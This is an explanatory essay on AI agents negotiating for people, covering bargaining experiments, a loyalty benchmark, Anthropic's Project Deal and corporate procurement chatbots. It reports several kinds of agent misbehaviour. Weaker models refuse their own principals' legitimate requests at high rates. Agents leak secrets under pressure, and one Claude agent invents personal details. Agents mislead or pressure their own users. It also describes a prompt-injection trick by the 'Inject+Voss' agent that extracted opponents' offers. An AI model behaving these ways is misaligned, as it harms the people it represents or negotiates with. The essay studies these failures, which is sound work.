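Liang and Xu also found agents accepting losing contracts in their simpler game, even though the prompts told them to reject any contract that would lose money. The strongest models never accepted one when bargaining with copies of themselves, and the middle models did so in 0.6% of negotiations. In the weakest group, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which uses reasoning, but only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does. The two models without reasoning were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

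In about four fifths of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder because the buyer has to average over possible levels of demand, while the seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. Ordinary software could easily catch these errors by calculating the principal's utility from each contract and blocking any contract that falls below the minimum. This check requires the principal's utility function, though not the other side's, so it would not help a principal who has never put a number on its priorities.

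Language models may also agree to deals too readily. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems act as suppliers and retailers, and found that they bargained much as people do but were more willing to reach agreement. This helps when talks would otherwise break down needlessly, but not when the principal has a better offer elsewhere.

### Keeping the principal's secrets

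A delegate can lose a negotiation by revealing its planned offers. In the MIT competition, an agent called Inject+Voss asked its opponents to list their planned offers, including their best and final one, and assured them that it would not be able to see the answer. Some complied, and Inject+Voss accepted the best offer on their list. It kept asking the others how it was supposed to accept their terms. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed but was in the bottom 12% for the impression it made on opponents, which lowered its overall ranking. The attack worked on GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may respond differently.

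Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether 13 models stay loyal to a principal while talking to someone with different interests. In each task, the principal gives the agent instructions, private facts and limits. A simulated counterparty then tries to extract information or concessions through questions, flattery and false deadlines. In one example, the principal is asking $15,000 for a used car and does not want the buyer to know that she would accept $12,000 or that she is keen to sell.

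The 75 tasks in the June 2026 benchmark cover six kinds of failure:

- revealing a secret directly, such as the $12,000 minimum
- giving in to pressure, such as an ultimatum to take $11,500
- hinting at the principal's situation, for example by telling the buyer that she seems eager to sell
- putting a secret in a document, such as a public listing
- revealing confidential information about someone else
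- refusing the principal's own legitimate request, such as one to summarise her notes.

Hints are especially relevant to hidden priorities, as in the earlier case of the buyer that mentions its idle production line.

The main comparison used 36 of the tasks, each with three prompts and five runs. Nine models failed their principals in less than 20% of cases, three failed in between 54% and 75%, and one was in between. The two groups failed in different ways. The table shows how often each problem occurred, both in the original tasks and in 24 new ones that Li and Shi wrote after finishing their training experiments.

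| | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret | Revealed a private limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine more reliable models, original tasks | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| More reliable models, new tasks | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Three least reliable models, original tasks | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| Least reliable models, new tasks | 82% | 1% | 0% |

The least reliable models rarely leaked anything because they refused so many requests, including those from their own principals. A test that measured only leaks would have ranked them as the safest. On the new tasks, leaks became more common among the better models. Reliability also varied among models from the same company. Qwen3-32B was in the reliable group, but the newer Qwen3.5-27B was not.

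Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty by putting seven rules in the prompt and by training smaller models to imitate a larger model that had the rules. Methods with fewer leaks had more refusals, and none did best on both. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small set of tasks and a few methods, so it doesn't rule out better methods.

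A principal may be able to avoid part of the trade-off by not telling the delegate its minimum price. Separate software could hold the figure and report only whether an offer is acceptable. The delegate then could not state the minimum outright, though a counterparty could still narrow it down by making many offers.

The scores have two weaknesses. First, language models judged whether each response was harmful. Three judges agreed perfectly on a sample of 60 responses, but the researchers had chosen ones that were clearly good or clearly bad. Second, one of the two authors works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle disputes for consumers. More importantly for negotiation, the benchmark doesn't measure how good a deal the agent gets. An agent could protect every secret and still sell the car for less than the buyer would have paid.

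### From assigned scores to real priorities

GPT-4o-mini was used in both Liang and Xu's experiment and the MIT competition, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the setting matters. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the overall figures for the weakest group imply that it reached agreement at least 90% of the time. In the final round of the MIT competition, which had different payoffs and prompts written by 197 people, the rate was below 70%. A firm therefore can't predict how often its delegate will reach agreement from a result for the same model with another prompt. *Agentic markets*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents may change markets, notes that language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies and that their performance depends strongly on prompts and other details of the set-up.

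Comparisons with people are also mixed. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, several language models and specially built Bayesian programs play the same trading games. People and language models earned similar totals, but the language models made more conservative proposals. The Bayesian programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, found that the models made extreme offers and hardly adjusted to which side was stronger. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the agents responded to differences in patience, but less than they should have. These games differ in too many ways to show which pattern is typical.

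By the end of 2026, stronger models were available than any used in these experiments. Models accepted loss-making contracts much less often as they improved, so current models would probably make few such errors in games this simple. How they would divide the surplus is harder to predict. When Alibaba's models each bargained with a copy of themselves, the strongest seller left the buyer 91% of the surplus, while the two weaker ones left 67% and 53%. A firm would have to test the version it plans to use, with its own prompt and against several likely opponents, and repeat the test after each update.

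More testing of this kind would not show whether a delegate understands its principal, because the prompts in the bargaining experiments contain exact profits or scores. A purchasing manager might write only that delivery is urgent and the budget is tight. Suppose the manufacturer from the pump example gives delivery a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.2, but its delegate reverses them. The delegate would value the cheap, slow contract at 6.2 and the faster one at 5.6, so it would choose the slow one, even though the manufacturer values the slow contract at 3.8 and the faster one at 6.8. If researchers scored the delegate by the weights in its prompt, they would count this choice as a success. To detect the error, they need principals with priorities of their own, like the employees whose belongings AI agents traded in Anthropic's *Project Deal*.

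## Trials in which agents act for real people

Real people have no assigned payoffs, so researchers cannot calculate how much each person gained. Someone buying a used bicycle may not know exactly what it is worth to her, in which case neither her agent nor a researcher can know. Researchers instead judge the outcomes by prices, surveys, and whether people accept the results.

Prices, acceptance and survey answers are each imperfect measures of a deal. If a seller would take $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $90, the surplus is $50 whether they agree on $45 or $85. An observer who sees only the price can't tell how large the surplus is or how the two sides divided it. Acceptance shows that a person preferred a deal to the alternative, but not by how much. Survey answers reflect how people felt about the negotiation as well as the terms of the deal.

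Some researchers recruit real people but assign their payoffs, so they can score the results exactly and still see how people instruct and use agents.

### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, an experiment in which its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of its employees. It published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging system. They never consulted the employees, even before closing a deal.

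Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed or which market was real. The real market was one of the all-Opus versions, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

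The same people and items appeared in all four markets, so the researchers could compare what the two models achieved for them. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
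| Price of items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price of the same item when selling, all markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying, all markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so an Opus agent gained roughly 12% or 13% on each item it bought or sold. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These gains came at the other party's expense, so they show how the agents divided the surplus. The two additional deals per person are better evidence that Opus created value, provided its principals were happy with them.

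Anthropic notes that some of the Opus agents' price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from better bargaining. Sales by an Opus agent to a Haiku agent averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 difference for the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the agents sold. Both models also came from one company. When models from different companies bargained in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a highly capable model was the weakest seller.

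#### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, which could be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, because someone whose bike sells for $38 has no reason to think that another agent would have got $65.

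However, the sample was too small to show that people were indifferent. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both results, 17 preferred the Opus agent's and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model. Even if 61% of people really preferred the Opus results, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The satisfaction ratings are also compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to about 0.7 points.

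The same caution applies to the finding that aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to start low and negotiate hard. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that gap came from the higher prices these sellers had asked for in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The estimated effect on the chance of a sale was an increase of 5 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18. In the much larger competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, the style of a prompt was consistently related to its results.

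The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade inexpensive things with colleagues. One asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice. Almost half of the participants said they would pay for a similar service, but other people might be less enthusiastic, and strangers might bargain harder.

### What a short interview leaves out

One agent judged its principal's taste very well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, not knowing that he had it. Weighting each item separately could not have prevented this mistake, because a snowboard's value depends on whether the buyer already has one. He could have stopped the purchase immediately if the agent had been able to ask him.

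Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model invented such details because it was playing the part of a person online. The dog's outing went ahead without trouble, but an agent that made up facts in a commercial negotiation could mislead the other side in its principal's name.

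Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents understood their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books. Their agents' rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as theirs, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing.

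Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The researchers concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Asking each person to rank a few books, as some of the elicitation methods described earlier would do, might therefore help more than improving the agents' bargaining skill. The researchers later re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

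### The people who write the prompts

In Project Deal, Claude conducted all the interviews that produced the agents' instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion about the importance of instructions, had each participant write their own prompts, one for a buyer and one for a seller of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, so the two agents had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked, and their bonus was a thousandth of the average surplus that their two agents earned.

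All participants had the same goal, so differing goals could not explain the differences in results. If everyone had written equally good prompts, the results would have varied only because of the language model's randomness. But the participants' measured characteristics, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

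Differences between people therefore persisted after they delegated the negotiation. If anything, the agents' results varied more than those of people who negotiated the same sale directly. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that those who negotiated directly most often agreed on an equal split. Both settings showed a gender gap, but in opposite directions. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency", and suggest that differences in this ability could become a new source of inequality.

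Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with this study, but the two studies tested different things. The Project Deal analysis tested whether one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, affected prices and sales. The text representation that Imas and colleagues used could capture any feature of a prompt, including a poor strategy or an unnecessary limit on price. Their participants also wrote complete negotiating strategies, which could contain more good and bad ideas than a few remarks in an interview.

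Assigned goals made the effect of a prompt measurable. If a real seller's agent accepts $18,500, an observer can't tell whether the seller wrote a bad prompt or wanted a quick sale. The seller's instructions also can't cover every situation, and she doesn't know what objective the model will pursue in the situations they leave out. *Agentic Interactions* calls this risk "specification hazard".

### Advice or delegation

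A person can also use an AI system without letting it negotiate alone. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three kinds of help in an experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips, for example seven red for three green. The researchers gave each person private values for the colours. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help available in each:

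- An adviser suggested a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the person had planned.
- A delegate made the move, and the person could not veto it.

All three used Gemini-2.5-Flash, and people could choose each turn whether to use it. Afterwards they said which kind of help they would want in another game. The researchers measured each group's surplus as a share of the most it could have earned, and compared the results with those of 72 groups from an earlier experiment without AI help.

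| Kind of help | Share of people who preferred it | Change in group surplus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 | 0.888 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.506 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.033 |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. Many who chose the adviser liked keeping control, but only access to the delegate seemed to raise the surplus. This evidence is suggestive, since the p-value for the delegate rises to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons. Groups without AI earned 0.537 of the maximum, and simulated groups in which the model made every move earned 0.595, a difference of 0.058. Access to the delegate produced a larger gain than that, although about a third of people never used it to make a proposal. Chance may have inflated this gain, or people and agents may do better together than either does alone.

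Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the adviser and the delegate to a "human filter". The model proposed more valuable trades than people did, but people with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades that looked fair. The time limit may also have contributed, because people had 60 seconds per move and the model used more than ten of them, leaving less time to consider its advice.

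People in the delegate games also made better trades when they acted without help. Their accepted proposals created an average surplus of 3.11, compared with 2.68 in the adviser games. The researchers interpret this as a benefit that spread from the delegates to everyone else. But people chose when to delegate, so some of the difference could come from which moves they kept for themselves.

The delegate in this experiment knew its principal's values exactly, so any change a person made could easily be a mistake. A real delegate knows much less, so a person who overrides it may be correcting an error, as the snowboard owner would have done. Keeping people involved also has drawbacks. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated users. Having a user to consult raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average, but agents misled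 or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

An AI system can also serve both parties at once. In 1985, Howard Raiffa proposed that negotiators first make their own agreement and then let a neutral third party look for a better one. The new agreement, called a post-settlement settlement, replaces the old one only if both sides accept it.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept the deal they made. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes after the deal. It had the signed agreement and the transcript, but saw a person's confidential instructions only if that person shared them. A second agent used both interviews to write a replacement deal,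 which each person compared with the original.

Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs that received one, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in this half of the experiment rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who kept their original deals. They also considered their agreements fairer.

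The proposals almost never changed the price, but they added terms such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer of the domain. All the proposals included terms other than the price, while only 16% of these pairs had included any in their own agreements.

Earlier systems were much less successful. As Yang and Nyarko report, Rangaswamy and Shell (1997) studied software that suggested improvements after a deal. Of 14 pairs that reached this stage with an inefficient agreement, six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, by Gettinger and colleagues (2016), 52 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements entered the post-settlement phase and 21 (13% of the 163) improved their deals.

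Those systems calculated improvements from preferences that the parties had stated before the negotiation, and Inspire did not let the parties revise them later. The parties then had to negotiate again to adopt a suggestion. After the deal, GPT-4.1 asked the parties about their interests and wrote the new contract for them, so they only had to answer questions and decide whether to accept it. But the 87% and 13% figures measure different things, because the earlier researchers checked for improvement using the parties' stated utilities, whereas Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances.

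#### Why it is safer to disclose after the price is fixed

A buyer who urgently needs a domain has a good reason to hide her deadline while she is negotiating the price. Once she and the seller have signed, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the agreed price, and she can refuse any new deal that would leave her worse off.

Suppose the two firms in the first example have signed the slow pump contract, which is worth 3.8 to the manufacturer and 3.2 to the supplier. The manufacturer tells a neutral intermediary that delivery matters most. The intermediary proposes the faster contract, worth 6.8 to the manufacturer and 4.7 to the supplier, and both firms accept. If the supplier learned of the urgency and demanded much more money for fast delivery, the manufacturer could keep the slow contract.

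A procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), which Yang and Nyarko describe, supports the idea that timing affects disclosure. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer liked best. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when competition could force them to pass on any savings, but 94% of winners recommended it after the auction had fixed the price. The web-domain experiment does not test this explanation directly, because GPT-4.1 did not interview anyone before a deal.

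Disclosure after a deal is safer, but it can still be costly:

- The parties still have to share the additional gain. A party could misreport its priorities to get more of it, as it could with the mediator described earlier.
- Parties who expect a second stage may behave differently in the first. A buyer might hold back an easy concession, such as quick payment, so that she can trade it later. The participants who had the AI stage knew about it before they started.
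- A proposal can reveal a secret even if the intermediary keeps the interviews confidential. If a pump supplier sees a new clause about fast delivery, it can ask for a higher price in the next contract.

#### Does acceptance mean that both sides gained?

Yang and Nyarko interpret the high acceptance rate as evidence that the intermediary routinely found Pareto improvements. This follows if each person understood the proposal, knew what they wanted and accepted only because they preferred it to the signed deal. The veto gave people some protection, since nobody had to give up the original agreement. But several features of the experiment could have led people to accept terms of little or no value to them.

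The sale was fictional, so nobody had to carry out the new terms. A real seller might not want to spend an afternoon helping the buyer transfer a domain, but someone playing the seller could promise this without having to do it. The instructions also said the AI system would look for "win-win improvements", and that participants' bonuses would depend on how good their final agreements were. A participant who was unsure about a new clause might reasonably have assumed that it would help.

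Of the 150 people, 139 (93%) accepted. The experiment did not include proposals that merely reworded the original deal, and we would need to know how many people would have accepted those to interpret this result. The 93% rate would be strong evidence that the new terms were valuable if 30% would have accepted a reworded deal, but almost no evidence if 90% would have.

The satisfaction ratings provide some independent support, but people who kept their original deals were not interviewed, and the attention of an interview may itself have raised the other group's satisfaction. The ratings also compare group averages, so they do not show that both members of any particular pair gained. Project Deal adds a reason for caution, because people whose agents got worse prices reported nearly the same satisfaction as the others. The safest conclusion is that most pairs preferred the new contract when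 they saw it beside the old one. Yang and Nyarko suggest using payoffs that researchers can score, giving people who keep their original deals a comparable conversation, or checking whether the parties carry out the new terms and value them afterwards.

If AI agents accepted deals on people's behalf, agreement would be even weaker evidence that the deals benefit those people, because some language models in the laboratory experiments accepted contracts that were worse for their principals than no deal.

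### Companies that already use negotiating agents

Companies have used automated negotiators for several years, mainly for small contracts. The best-known example is Walmart. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that the company has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about 20% had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Walmart licensed Pactum's software, which negotiates with a supplier's human representative through a chatbot. Two of the article's four writers were Walmart managers, so it is not an independent account.

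The first trial took place at Walmart's Canadian business in 2021, before the language models in the recent experiments existed. It involved 89 suppliers and lasted three months, according to ProcureCon, which organises procurement conferences. A chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart later used the system in the United States, Chile and South Africa. ASCM, an association of supply-chain professionals, repeats press figures of a 68% agreement rate and average savings of 3%. It also notes that Walmart sets limits in advance on what the chatbot may concede.

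The savings figure appears to come from the chatbot's vendor, Pactum. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes it to the company, whose chief had earlier told Fortune (2021) that Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Even if these figures are accurate, they do not show that the chatbot bargains better than a person. Many of the suppliers had never negotiated their terms, so a saving may show only that some negotiation is better for Walmart than none. The figures also do not show whether the suppliers gained anything in return.

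Most suppliers seem to like the process. Fox Business reports that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum's *Capture savings* puts the figure at 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. But a supplier can find a negotiation convenient and still get a poor deal. A teaching case on Pactum from Thunderbird, a business school, describes difficulties in maintaining relationships with suppliers.

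Other results come only from the vendor. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies use its agents for $55 billion of spending, and that Honeywell has run over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Later payment helps the buyer but can reduce the two firms' total surplus. Suppose the supplier borrows at 12% a year and the buyer at 5%. Paying a bill 30 days later costs the supplier about 1% of its value but saves the buyer only about 0.4%. Both firms would gain from earlier payment in return for a discount between those two figures. Pactum's agents can make such trades because they can offer early-payment discounts and larger orders as part of a deal. A researcher evaluating these trades would need to know the supplier's borrowing costs as well as the buyer's savings.

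According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies whose agents already close deals have yet to settle whether an agent may sign a contract by itself. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side, before letting its own agents negotiate for users.

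*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, describes a Walmart system that settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. The shipping company Maersk also uses a negotiating system, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. If it did so by learning what the supplier would concede, the supplier had good reason to be careful about what it revealed, even after a deal was done.
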